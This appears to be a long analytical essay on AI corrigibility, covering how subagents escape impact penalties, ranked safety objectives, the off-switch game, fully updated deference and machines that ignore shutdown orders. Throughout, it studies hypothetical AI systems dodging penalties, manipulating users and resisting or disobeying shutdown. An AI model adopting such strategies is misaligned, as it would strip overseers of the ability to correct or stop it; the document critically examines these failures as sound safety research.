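Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) finds that inaction rollouts, which look several idle turns ahead, make it harder for an agent to escape the penalty by building a subagent. The subagent can't tell the imagined future from the real one, because the first robot does nothing in both, so it has to keep the first robot's abilities steady throughout the rollout. If the rollout has a fixed length, though, the subagent could presumably stand idle until it ends. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the rollouts ended at the ninth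 time step, so the wait would be short.

### What survives under the inaction baseline

The inaction baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, so the robot cannot cancel the penalty by stopping. Armstrong uses a different grid for this case, in which the robot can walk to the red button and starts eight moves away from it. The robot can reach the blue button through a short corridor that runs right past the red button or a long, winding one that stays clear of it. With an auxiliary reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's attainable utility at the start is 0.9⁸ = 0.43.

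The first case is a penalty on *gains* alone. A robot next to the red button could press it in one turn, so its attainable utility there is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.47. The robot therefore takes the winding corridor. But it can send a subagent down the short corridor without a penalty, because the robot itself is still at its starting point, eight moves from the button.

The penalty still restricts the subagent somewhat. If the subagent were going to press the red button, the first robot could collect the auxiliary reward just by waiting, and the robot's attainable utility would rise. So a rule against becoming able to press the button has turned into a rule against pressing it. Armstrong compares this weaker rule to an older proposal, which describes the world by billions of measurements and penalizes an agent for changing them. Naiff and Goel give the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing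 price of the Shanghai stock exchange as examples. Such a rule restricts what the subagent does but hardly limits how powerful it becomes.

The first robot also has to give up some control over the subagent. If it could shout "go south" and the subagent obeyed, it could get the red button pressed in one turn, and the penalty of 0.47 would return.

A penalty on *losses* is harder to escape. Suppose there is only one set of legs, and the robot gives them to an independent subagent. The robot can no longer reach the red button, so its attainable utility drops from 0.43 to 0 and it incurs a penalty of 0.43. It can avoid this by building a subagent that obeys orders, because being able to send the subagent to the button counts as being able to reach it. But then the two robots together still have the ability the penalty was meant to protect.

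Turner's penalty counts gains and losses alike. To satisfy it, the subagent has to stay close enough to reach the red button within eight turns and go there if ordered, taking exactly eight turns. Armstrong compares this to spending cash to keep little in one's pocket while carrying a bank card.

Armstrong's results for the different kinds of penalty are as follows:

| What the penalty counts | Stepwise baseline | Inaction baseline |
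|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world itself | escaped | holds |
| Losses of the agent's own abilities | escaped | holds |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | escaped | mostly escaped |

With the inaction baseline, the version of relative reachability that counts only losses still keeps states within reach, as intended. Attainable utility preservation was meant to limit power, and it fails to do so. Naiff and Goel doubt that relative reachability is safe either, because a very powerful agent has so many actions available that it could do great damage and still be able to reach every state it could reach before. They add that the agent could persuade a person to do the work instead of building another agent.

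It is less clear how easily an agent could do this outside a small grid. With many auxiliary rewards, the subagent would have to keep many of the first agent's abilities steady at once. Armstrong replies that a capable agent would also have many more ways to do so, and that the penalty only has to be lower than it would be without a subagent, not zero. His reply seems right, but nobody in this exchange built an agent that found the trick by itself.

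The obvious repair is to count the subagent's abilities too, which requires defining a subagent. But the thing that presses the blue button could be very simple, such as Armstrong's example of a boulder that the robot sets rolling past the red button. One can ask what the robot would have achieved if it had pursued the red button, but that question makes no sense for a boulder. A commenter on the post considered removing the comparison with doing nothing, so that any high level of ability would count against the agent. The formula doesn't distinguish people from subagents, however, and the commenter objected that the agent would then have an incentive to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goal.

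### The same escape without a subagent

Armstrong claims more generally that an agent can lower the penalty by restricting its own future actions. Suppose the robot locks its steering so that it cannot turn while walking. The rule then lets it walk straight past the red button, because it could never turn aside to press it. The rule was supposed to cover what the robot could do, but it again restricts only what the robot does.

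A penalty on losses would apply to a locked robot, because it can no longer reach the red button. The robot could avoid this penalty too by fitting itself with a time lock, so that it needed exactly eight turns to reach the red button from any square. Its attainable utility would then stay at 0.43 all the way down the short corridor.

Armstrong's "ultimate" subagent combines the two methods and is, in effect, the original agent without the penalty. It is a second agent that holds the first in a box inside it and is committed to obeying the first agent's orders in circumstances that will never arise.

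### Turner's reply

Three days after Armstrong's summary, Turner published a revised penalty. The auxiliary rewards were only a proxy for power, and a clever agent could gain power in ways that the proxy did not register. But an agent seeks power in order to earn more of its *main* reward, R, so Turner made R the auxiliary reward as well:

λ × |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)| / Q_R(s, ∅).

To keep this penalty at zero, a subagent would have to hold down the agent's ability to earn R, but the agent wanted the subagent to help it earn R. Turner also pointed out that the penalty can only subtract from the agent's reward, so the agent can never expect to earn more with the penalty than it could from R alone. If its ability to earn R stays low, the total reward it can expect also stays low.

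Turner then made three adjustments. The comparison ignores reward earned on the current turn, so that finishing the task adds no penalty, and it counts only gains. The denominator is now the amount the agent loses by idling for a turn, instead of Q_R(s, ∅), so that small changes still register. In the off-switch test, an agent with the final formula disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, while an agent with the original one-step penalty did so whenever λ was 1 or less.

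The inequality is correct, but the argument still fails, because the inequality helps only if the agent's ability to earn R starts low. An agent that could build a powerful subagent has a high Q_R before it acts, and carrying out the plan does not raise it. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, made the general point that in a predictable world, an optimal agent already knows how much it will be able to earn, so following its plan never changes its estimate. The penalty does capture the advantage of working this turn over waiting.

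Armstrong also showed how to remove that advantage, using a trick found by a commenter called Ofer. Suppose the subagent takes 10 turns to build. The agent programs the subagent so that, if it is ready on time, it holds both of them back for one turn and starts earning R on turn 12. If the agent pauses for a turn during the work, the subagent is ready on turn 11 and also starts on turn 12. Working and waiting are therefore worth the same, so the penalty is zero on every turn, and the agent loses one turn of reward in total. Once the subagent is running, the first agent does nothing forever, as before.

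Turner accepted the example and largely agreed with Armstrong that the underlying problem was that an agent can restrict its own future actions. No adjustment had closed the loophole. Turner took this as some evidence that it was harder to fix than the others, but not as strong evidence that it was fatal, because earlier objections to the method had also looked fatal and turned out to be fixable.

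Victoria Krakovna objected that the revision cannot prevent side effects even in principle, whereas random auxiliary rewards can. For example, an AI rewarded for designing new viruses in a laboratory would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, because that makes it better at its job, but not for letting a virus escape and start a pandemic, because that doesn't. Krakovna was also unconvinced that catastrophes generally come from seeking power, since an accidental nuclear war would not require anyone to take over the world. And because the main reward and the penalty now directly oppose each other, she expected the agent to either do nothing or simply maximize R, depending on λ.

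Turner replied that the idea is sound even if the equations are not. In his example, a factory owner tells a manager to make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines, and the manager can still plan ahead. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine or make the workers stay longer. Turner thought these were good questions but had no answer ready. The instruction works between people because the owner and the manager already share a rough idea of what counts as capacity, which the formula was supposed to supply.

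In later comments, Turner suggested, without much confidence, that random auxiliary rewards or a different baseline might still help. Turner has since rejected a premise of the exchange, that a reward function specifies an agent's goal. He now holds that reward shapes a system during training but does not necessarily become what the system pursues. If that is right, the measure still has the loophole, and Armstrong's argument still applies to agents that search for the highest-scoring plan, but it may not apply to every trained network.

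### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes an impact penalty one part of a larger design. The agent maximizes α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where the weights α decrease down the list:

- *Deference* (U₁) is +1 if the agent waits for a human's approval, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
- *Switch access* (U₂) penalizes any change in the expected chance that the off switch works.
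- *Truthfulness* (U₃) is +1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
- *Low impact* (U₄) is a version of Turner's penalty, between −1 and 0.
- *Task* (U₅) is ordinary usefulness, between −B and B.

The gaps between the weights are large enough that deference outweighs anything the agent could gain on the other terms. With B = 1 and weights of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1, an agent that waits scores at least 8 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at its task. An agent that acts without approval scores at most −8 + 4 + 1 = −3, so the optimal agent waits. Nayebi uses this kind of argument to prove that in a single round an optimal agent waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. The agent has only three moves in that round (act, wait or switch off), and the theorem does not cover creating other agents.

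Unlike Turner's, this impact term uses no Q-values. Its auxiliary quantities are facts about the present state, such as whether the off switch works, and the penalty is the change in the agent's beliefs about them over one step. The penalty therefore doesn't refer to the agent's own abilities, which brings it closer to the billions of measurements. It also uses a world that stands still as its baseline, so the agent cannot escape all later penalties by doing nothing. If a subagent starts moving things around, those changes count. Unfortunately, so do changes made by the weather and by other people, which gives the agent the same kind of reason to interfere as the agent that took away the sushi had.

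Nayebi also claims that the optimal agent's impact penalty is exactly zero. The proof assumes that some truthful message will achieve this. But if the human approves a task that changes one of the listed facts, no message can bring the penalty to zero. Since low impact takes priority over the task, the agent seems to have a reason to choose whichever true statements are most likely to make the human refuse.

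A further theorem covers several rounds and allows for errors in learning the five objectives and in planning. It bounds the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or incurs an impact penalty. The bound requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor and the task's weight is multiplied by B. The margin for low impact is at most α₄, and the top four weights add up to more than 4α₄, so γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8 and γ below 1/9. Nayebi gives a limit of up to 1/3, which seems to overlook the three larger weights. He suggests clipping the rewards when γ is higher but doesn't work out how that affects the margins. At γ = 1/9, a reward two turns away counts for 1/81 of its value, compared with 99% at the discount factor that Turner and colleagues used.

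The bound also multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term per round. If γ is 1/9, this factor exceeds 400 million over ten rounds. The same theorem guarantees a net benefit to people only if every permitted action has the highest value the model allows and the error is zero.

Nayebi's model treats creating a subagent as a separate action, called "spawn", and the theorem assumes that whatever this action creates inherits the same five objectives. Subagents are therefore safe by stipulation, much as Hudson stipulates a list of actions that create agents. The assumption would close the gap if it covered everything an agent could build, but Armstrong's robot picks up parts and attaches legs without ever taking a spawn action.

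Nayebi proves that a general inspection can't replace inheritance, because no program can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate the safety conditions. For any computer program, one can construct an agent that does something catastrophic if and only if that program eventually halts. A perfect inspector would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The proof doesn't rule out checking a restricted class of designs, or checking any agent over a fixed number of steps, and Nayebi shows that the latter is feasible.

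The ranking gives some protection that Turner's penalty lacked, because the robot would have to ask before attaching the legs. Whether asking stops the robot depends on the human understanding what the parts are for. Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can leave out crucial information, and relies on the impact term to make up for it. But a subagent that stands idle at first may not have changed any of the listed facts by the time the human has to decide. If it starts moving five turns later, with γ below 1/9, its changes count for less than a fifty-thousandth of their full weight.

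## Deference that shrinks as the machine grows confident

Nayebi makes a machine defer by ranking deference above its other objectives. In an older proposal, deference is meant to come from uncertainty instead. If a machine wants to do what a person prefers but is unsure what that is, it has a reason to let the person decide, because it can learn about their preferences from the decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small model of this idea. The machine in this model treats a press of the shutdown button as evidence that it was about to do something bad, whereas under utility indifference it is compensated for the press.

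### The game and its theorem

A machine is considering an action that would be worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine has three options:

- *Act* without consulting the human, which is worth U.
- *Switch itself off*, which is worth 0.
- *Defer*, by proposing the action and waiting. The human either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches the machine off, which is worth 0.

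The machine's only goal is to maximize the human's utility, so both players have the same objective. The human is rational, which here means they allow the action if U is zero or more and press the switch if U is negative.

The proof takes each possible value of U in turn. If U is positive, the human allows the action, so deferring is worth the same as acting and more than switching off. If U is negative, the human presses the switch, so deferring is worth the same as switching off and more than acting. Deferring is therefore always worth the larger of U and 0, and the machine's expected gain over its best alternative is

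Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

which cannot be negative. If the machine thinks that U might be positive and might be negative, Δ is above zero, and deferring is strictly better than both alternatives.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the paper, later illustrated the theorem with a hotel booking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through the numbers. A digital assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and its belief about the value of the booking to her is uniform from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth the average, 10. If the assistant asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth

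0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

The theorem requires that Alice's answer depend on what she wants. If lightning rather than Alice triggered the switch, with some fixed probability, waiting could never be better than both acting and switching off, because the strike would give the machine no information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare that case to utility indifference, which at best makes the agent indifferent to the switch. In their game, the machine strictly prefers to leave the switch working and has no reason to press it itself.

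The argument resembles a theorem I. J. Good proved in 1967, that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser expect to do worse. Neth points out that Good's theorem does not cover some reasonable agents. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may turn down free information because it could be misleading. An agent that is not certain it will update its beliefs correctly may also turn it down, and exact updating is so hard to compute that a realistic machine should have some doubt about whether it will do so correctly. But the protection can disappear even in a machine that reasons perfectly.

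### How quickly the gain disappears

For a uniform belief, the gain has a simple formula. Suppose the machine thinks that U is equally likely to lie anywhere from −a to b, and that b is at least as large as a, so that acting is the best alternative to asking. Asking makes a difference only if U is negative. The probability of this is a/(a + b), and in those cases the human's refusal prevents an average loss of a/2. Multiplying the two gives

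Δ = a²/(2(a + b)).

If a is larger than b, the best alternative is to switch off, and the same reasoning gives b²/(2(a + b)). The table shows the hotel example and two more confident beliefs.

| Belief about U | Chance of refusal | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 |

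From the top row to the bottom, the chance of refusal falls by a factor of 40, but the gain falls by a factor of 1,600 because a is squared in the formula. As the machine becomes more confident, refusals become rarer and each one prevents less harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the gain from deferring for bell-shaped beliefs, and it also tends to zero as the spread shrinks. If the machine expects an action to be worth 10, the gain is about 0.83 when the standard deviation is 10, 0.04 when it is 5, and 0.00002 when it is 2.5.

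A machine that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by deferring. If it knows the action is worth 50, it gets 50 whether it acts or defers. The theorem still holds, because deferring is no worse than acting. But the machine has no reason to prefer deferring, so any chance that the human will refuse by mistake is enough to make it act alone.

The machine also stops asking before it reaches certainty if questions take up Alice's time and attention. Suppose each question reduces her utility by 0.1. Asking is then worthwhile in the first two rows of the table but not in the third. For a belief 100 units wide, the machine stops asking when the gain from asking, a²/200, is less than 0.1, which happens when a is below about 4.5. A smaller reduction would lower this threshold, but any fixed reduction exceeds the gain once the machine is confident enough.

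*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives the example of a household robot that asks permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. Such a robot would be safe but so annoying as to be useless, so the best robot sometimes acts without asking. ("CIRL" stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the wider family of games to which the off-switch game belongs. A human and a machine share a utility function that only the human knows, and the machine learns about it from what the human does. Researchers now often call these *assistance games*.)

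If the machine's beliefs are accurate, its decision not to ask is hard to call a failure, since Alice would not want to give up 0.1 for a question that gains her 0.005. Confidence doesn't always make the gain small, because a one in 10,000 chance of losing 100,000 is enough by itself to make asking worth 10. But the machine calculates the gain from its own beliefs, which may be wrong. If it believes that U lies between −1 and 99 when the true range is −40 to 60, it skips the question to save Alice 0.1, and she misses an average gain of 8.

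A designer could try to prevent this by making the machine less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait for approval but made it less useful, because a robot that doesn't know what its customer likes doesn't know what to propose. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

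### Learning first and acting alone later

In the off-switch game, the machine can find out what the human thinks only by giving the human control of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. If the machine had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and decide for itself.

The Arbital article *updated deference* develops this into the problem of *fully updated deference*, in which a machine has no reason left to defer once it has learned all it expects to learn. In the article's example, a machine is unsure which of three goals is right. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button, and concludes that the first goal is wrong. It then gives each of the other two a probability of 50%.

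To put numbers on this, suppose that fully achieving a goal is worth 100 if that goal is right and 0 if it is wrong, and that humans left to themselves would achieve 60 by the right standard. The machine's options are then as follows:

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Carry on with the first goal | 0 |
| Switch to either of the other two | 50 |
| Split the effort between them | 50 |
| Shut down and leave it to the humans | 60 |
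| Avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right, then pursue it | 100, minus the cost of learning |

If the policy in the last row were unavailable, the machine would shut down. A longer list of possible goals would make shutdown even more attractive than guessing, because a guess among 1,000 equally likely goals would be worth only 0.1. But the policy in the last row is better than shutdown unless learning lowers the payoff by more than 40. Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to value what the humans know, but the machine can get that knowledge without obeying them.

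If a machine can foresee that it will eventually know enough to do better alone, it has a reason to avoid being shut down even before it finishes learning. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces an account of this from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in which an AI works out what its learning would eventually lead it to value, then ignores "the frantically waving humans" who say that the learning went wrong.

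*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a milder case. In an off-switch game lasting 100 rounds, the machine has two possible actions. It proposes one, and the human tells it to shut down. The machine learns that this action is bad but learns nothing about the other, and 99 rounds remain. Its best policy is to disobey, do nothing for the rest of the round and propose the other action in the next. The essay restores obedience by giving the human a third answer, "wait". If the human says "shut down" instead, the machine can infer that neither action is worth taking. This works because there are only two actions and the human knows the value of both. With an open-ended list of actions, the machine would have to infer from the order that nothing it could do or learn later would be worthwhile.

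The Arbital article considers several ways to stop the machine from learning its way out of deference:

- The designer could make it believe that it cannot find out which goal is right by watching people. But the machine defers because it believes that what people do reflects the right goal, and if that is so, watching them is informative.
- People might behave in a way that is fairly good under all of the remaining goals, so that watching them does not settle which goal is right. But then a more capable machine could probably find a plan that is even better under all of them.
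- The designer could give the machine doubts that no observation would resolve. It would then average over them and act as if it had a single fixed goal.

A comment below the article gives a good argument for shutdown. After shutting the machine down, people would probably fix it or build a better one rather than carry on unaided, so the 60 in the table may be far too low. If they could achieve 97 with a repaired machine, and the present machine would lose 5 by learning, it should accept shutdown. But it would have to believe that the repaired machine would do better, and a machine that expects its own learning to succeed has little reason to believe that.

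In a short exchange with Yudkowsky, printed in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Russell replies that the game also covers the machine's plan to stay on and keep observing. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley.) He says the machine should announce this plan like any other and let people switch it off, unless it is already certain what they will decide. He sees no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, and says the machine has a reason to ask if observing might do harm.

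Within the game, this seems correct. If the machine would achieve 95 by staying on and the humans would achieve only 60 alone, a rational human who knows this will not press the switch. When people do press it, they must expect the machine to do worse than it predicts, so either they or the machine is mistaken. Fully updated deference therefore does the most harm when the machine is wrong and cannot detect its error.

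### When the machine is confident of the wrong thing

Carey (2017) constructs such machines in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. The reward function includes one number, θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the human knows θ. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the reward function, but the machine does not allow for that possibility.

The machine chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one. The risky action's true value is 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A machine with the sign error calculates 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it about θ. With probability 5%, the machine has the error *and* θ is 1, which contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the expected value of the game. The other 95% of cases contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the human's expected value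 is negative whatever they advise.

Carey then adds an option to shut down, worth 0, after the machine has begun the risky action. When the human orders a shutdown, the faulty machine ignores the order. It assumes that the human chooses at random less than 1% of the time and otherwise chooses correctly. It also believes that carrying on is worth at least 2, so it concludes that a human choosing correctly would never tell it to stop, and it treats the order as one of the rare random choices. In terms of the hotel example, the machine assigns no probability to values below zero, so a is 0 and so is the gain from deferring.

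These figures are stipulated, so they show what can happen, not how often it would. Carey argues that the details matter little and that an error in the machine's prior (its initial beliefs) could have the same effect. The earlier theorems, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and by Smitha Milli and colleagues, do not rule this out, because they assume that the machine's beliefs about the human's reward are correct. In the terms used earlier, Carey's case is a false model, because the theorem is valid but the machine does not satisfy its assumptions. The shrinking gain is a missed aim, because it occurs even when every assumption holds.

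Milli and colleagues proposed that the machine check for this error by obeying for a trial period and measuring how well its model predicts the human's instructions. If the predictions were poor, it would obey from then on. Carey's counterexample shows that this check can fail when the machine cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one. The human always asks for the good action, but the machine registers both as the same action, so it scores its predictions as perfect. After the trial period, it takes the bad action every time. If the good action were shutting down, the machine would ignore every order to do so and still rate its model of the human as accurate.

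### Whether a machine that has learned our values needs an off switch

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether this sort of disobedience is desirable. Those who defend it argue that a machine that has correctly learned what people want will shut down when that is best for them, so there is no need to make it obey. *Human Control* partly supports this argument. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever carrying on would be worse for the human, whether or not anybody has asked it to. They prove that such an agent leaves the human no worse off on average than the neutral level, provided that shutting it down would not itself do harm. They also prove that CIRL produces such an agent under certain conditions, including that the agent knows the human's values.

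But shutdown alignment does not keep people in control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user asks. The chatbot is shutdown aligned because it always shuts down when it should. If the user's values changed so that they wanted only obedience from the chatbot, its behaviour would be worth −1 to them, compared with 0 for shutting it down. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in the exchange with Russell. A perfect rule for learning human values would produce what he calls an "aligned Sovereign", an AI that people can trust to act alone. This would be a very good outcome, but the AI would not let anyone switch it off or edit the rule.

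Russell also argues that a machine with a sound prior would never become certain of something false. The 2022 article illustrates fully updated deference with an AI that considers only three possibilities: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It asks people for their favourite colour, kills them, and fills the universe with red paperclips. Russell objects that this could happen only if the designer had given every other goal a probability of zero. A machine with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

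A broad prior prevents the worst version of the problem, in which the machine gives the truth a probability of zero and no evidence can raise it. But a probability above zero may still be too low. Suppose a machine values a plan at 100 if it isn't ruinous, and assigns a one-in-a-million probability that it is. People then protest, which the machine treats as 1,000 times as likely if the plan is ruinous, so the probability of ruin rises to about one in a thousand. If ruin is worth −1,000,000, the plan is now worth about −900 and the machine stops. If ruin is worth −10,000, the plan is still worth about 90 and the machine carries on despite the protests. Whether it stops therefore depends on numbers that somebody had to get roughly right beforehand. Neth makes the same criticism, arguing that the game was supposed to remove the need to specify the right reward function, but the right prior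 is presumably just as hard to specify.

Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how long the doubt would last. Yudkowsky holds that a machine stops exploring when it expects no further evidence worth gathering, and that this can happen well before it is certain. It then acts on the average of its remaining beliefs, which Yudkowsky expects to be far from human values under any learning rule anyone can currently write down. Russell expects the error to be smaller. Even if the prior excluded people's true utility function, the machine might settle on one that was only 0.1% different. People would then get at least 99.9% of the best possible result, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

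This reply assumes that a small error in the utility function means a small loss for people. But a function that misjudges only one outcome in a thousand could still be disastrous if it ranks that outcome highest. Yudkowsky, however, does not prove his prediction in the exchange.

Russell's case that learning values is progress is more convincing. The 2022 article objects that assistance games only move the problem up a level, since somebody must get the rules for learning values right. Russell compares this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing an algorithm and proving it correct is much easier than guessing the answer, even though the algorithm has to be right. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly simpler than the values themselves.

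Still, this is progress towards a machine that nobody needs to switch off rather than towards an off switch. If deference comes from uncertainty, then once the uncertainty has gone, safety depends entirely on whether the value-learning procedure gives the right answer with unlimited evidence. Researchers wanted an off switch because they did not expect to get such a procedure right the first time. If the procedure is faulty, the machine may ignore the switch when it is most needed. This objection is weaker if the machine will stay uncertain for a long time. While it has a lot left to learn from people, it has good reason to keep asking them, and its designers might improve the procedure. But they would have to do so before the machine could predict what it would eventually conclude.

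A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* says that a CIRL agent lets people correct its beliefs about what they want, but not the assumptions it uses to interpret those corrections. According to the essay, which is more optimistic, the disobedient agents in its examples mostly pause or wait for more information and are unlikely to go ahead with the plan people just rejected. That is true of the examples with two actions, but Carey's faulty machine continues with the action it has been told to stop.

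It is also unclear how to build either machine. Developers train current AI systems by gradually adjusting them to score well on some measure, and the 2022 article points out that this process has no obvious place for a prior over human values. Russell replies that this limitation is specific to deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that people program directly.

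Some designs therefore do not rely on uncertainty for deference. Nayebi's ranked objectives do not weaken as the machine learns. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but makes the human's shutdown command a separate variable, which the human sends along with their preferences. Carey suggests a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the machine and is simple enough for programmers to verify. In the game with the sign error, hard-coding the machine to obey makes the expected value positive. The human recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the machine starts the risky one. This strategy yields 1 with a sound machine and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

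But if the faulty machine can find a way around the point where the order takes effect, it does so, and the expected loss returns. Carey therefore also requires that the machine have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even when its reward function and prior are wrong. Carey thought it feasible to describe such a system within CIRL but left the design open. These requirements are similar to those Soares and colleagues set for the shutdown button, and uncertainty about human preferences alone does not satisfy them.

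## Deference when the human errs or knows less than the machine

A machine that is unsure what a human wants has a reason to ask, but the theorem that shows this assumes that the human answers correctly and knows everything the machine knows. If either assumption fails, the machine may do better to act without asking, even while it is still uncertain.

### How small an error rate is enough

Take the assistant that is fairly confident Alice wants the hotel, with a belief uniform from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40. With probability 0.9 the hotel is good for her and worth 45 on average, and otherwise it is worth −5 on average. Neth adds a probability e that her answer is wrong. After asking, the assistant books in two situations. Either she wants the hotel and says so, which contributes 0.9 × (1 − e) × 45, or she doesn't want it and approves anyway, which contributes 0.1 × e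 × (−5). Deferring is therefore worth

40.5 × (1 − e) − 0.5 × e = 40.5 − 41e.

This falls below 40 once e exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. The assistant's uncertainty has not changed, but it now does better to book without asking.

Nearly all of the loss comes from mistaken refusals, because they block good bookings, which are more common than bad ones and gain more than bad ones lose. At an error rate of 2%, a refusal is still correct about 84% of the time. But the other 16% of refusals block bookings worth 45 on average, so booking after she refuses has an expected value of about 2.8, and the assistant would book anyway.

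If the assistant's belief is uniform from −a to b, with b at least as large as a, the same reasoning limits Alice's error rate to a²/(a² + b²). An assistant with a belief from −40 to 60 would keep asking Alice unless she was wrong more than about 31% of the time. With a belief from −1 to 99, the limit is about 0.01%.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lets the human err at different rates on good and bad proposals. The calculation uses the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human answers correctly in each case. Acting is better than asking when the benefit the human would wrongly block outweighs the harm she would rightly block. In the hotel example, this condition is 40.5e > 0.5 × (1 − e), which holds when the error rate e exceeds the same 1.2%.

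Wängberg and colleagues present the five numbers as sufficient for any belief and any pattern of errors. That seems too strong, because the formula works only if the error rate does not depend on how good or bad the proposal is. Suppose Alice answers at random when the hotel is worth between −5 and 5 to her, and correctly otherwise. She is wrong 5% of the time, and the formula gives asking a value of 39.25. The true value is higher, at 40.375, because her mistakes all concern bookings that hardly matter to her, so the assistant should ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had assumed errors of roughly this kind, which are most common when little is at stake. Whether a machine should defer therefore depends on how much is at stake when the human errs, as well as on how often the human errs.

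### Orders from an imperfect human

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and may follow or ignore each one. The robot uses the orders to estimate how much the human cares about various features of the outcome. The paper proves that the best such robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. With an imperfect human, the robot obeys less often as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are actually best. The less rational the human, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the more slowly it learns, because the orders are noisier.

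If the robot's model of the human is right, this disobedience benefits the human. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches on manual mode by accident.

Milli and colleagues then gave simulated robots faulty models. A robot that was missing some of the features the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than blind obedience. Misjudging how often the human errs also changes what the theoretically best robot does, but it does not affect a simpler robot that ignores its prior and adopts whichever preferences make the past orders most probable. The simpler robot is also at least as likely to obey the first order as any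 other robot that infers preferences from orders. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

Some choices look like errors only because the person cannot rank the options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers such choices between two options, as happens when developers ask people which of two chatbot answers is better. A person who cannot rank the two may choose one today and the other tomorrow. The paper proves that such a person looks imperfectly rational to the machine, which weakens the machine's reason to defer. It proposes letting people say that they cannot compare the options.

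The same three researchers had earlier recast the off-switch game in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), where the machine learns a person's tastes from a set of comparisons. Their main conclusion, like the original one, is that uncertainty is necessary for deference to an imperfect human but does not guarantee it. In 1,000 simulations, a machine that kept only a single best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred, while machines that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Another result qualifies the claim that uncertainty is necessary. If the human errs only when two options are too close to tell apart, even a machine that is certain loses nothing by deferring when the options are further apart.

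### Machines that do not want the answer

Neth also argues that a machine may not value learning, because Good's theorem on free information does not apply to some reasonable agents, including those that do not use precise probabilities.

A small example shows how caution can lead a machine to avoid asking. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth 2 and a 10% chance of being worth −1, and the human's answer is right 90% of the time. The machine starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the *square* of the probability of doing at least that well. (This is a simple case of a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which Neth cites.) Acting immediately is worth −1 + 0.9² × 3 = 1.43. After a refusal, the action is equally likely to be good or bad, so acting would be worth −1 + 0.5² × 3 = −0.25, and the machine would switch itself off. If it asks,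 it therefore ends up with 2 with probability 0.81, 0 with probability 0.18 and −1 with probability 0.01, which it values at

−1 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.81² × 2 = 1.29.

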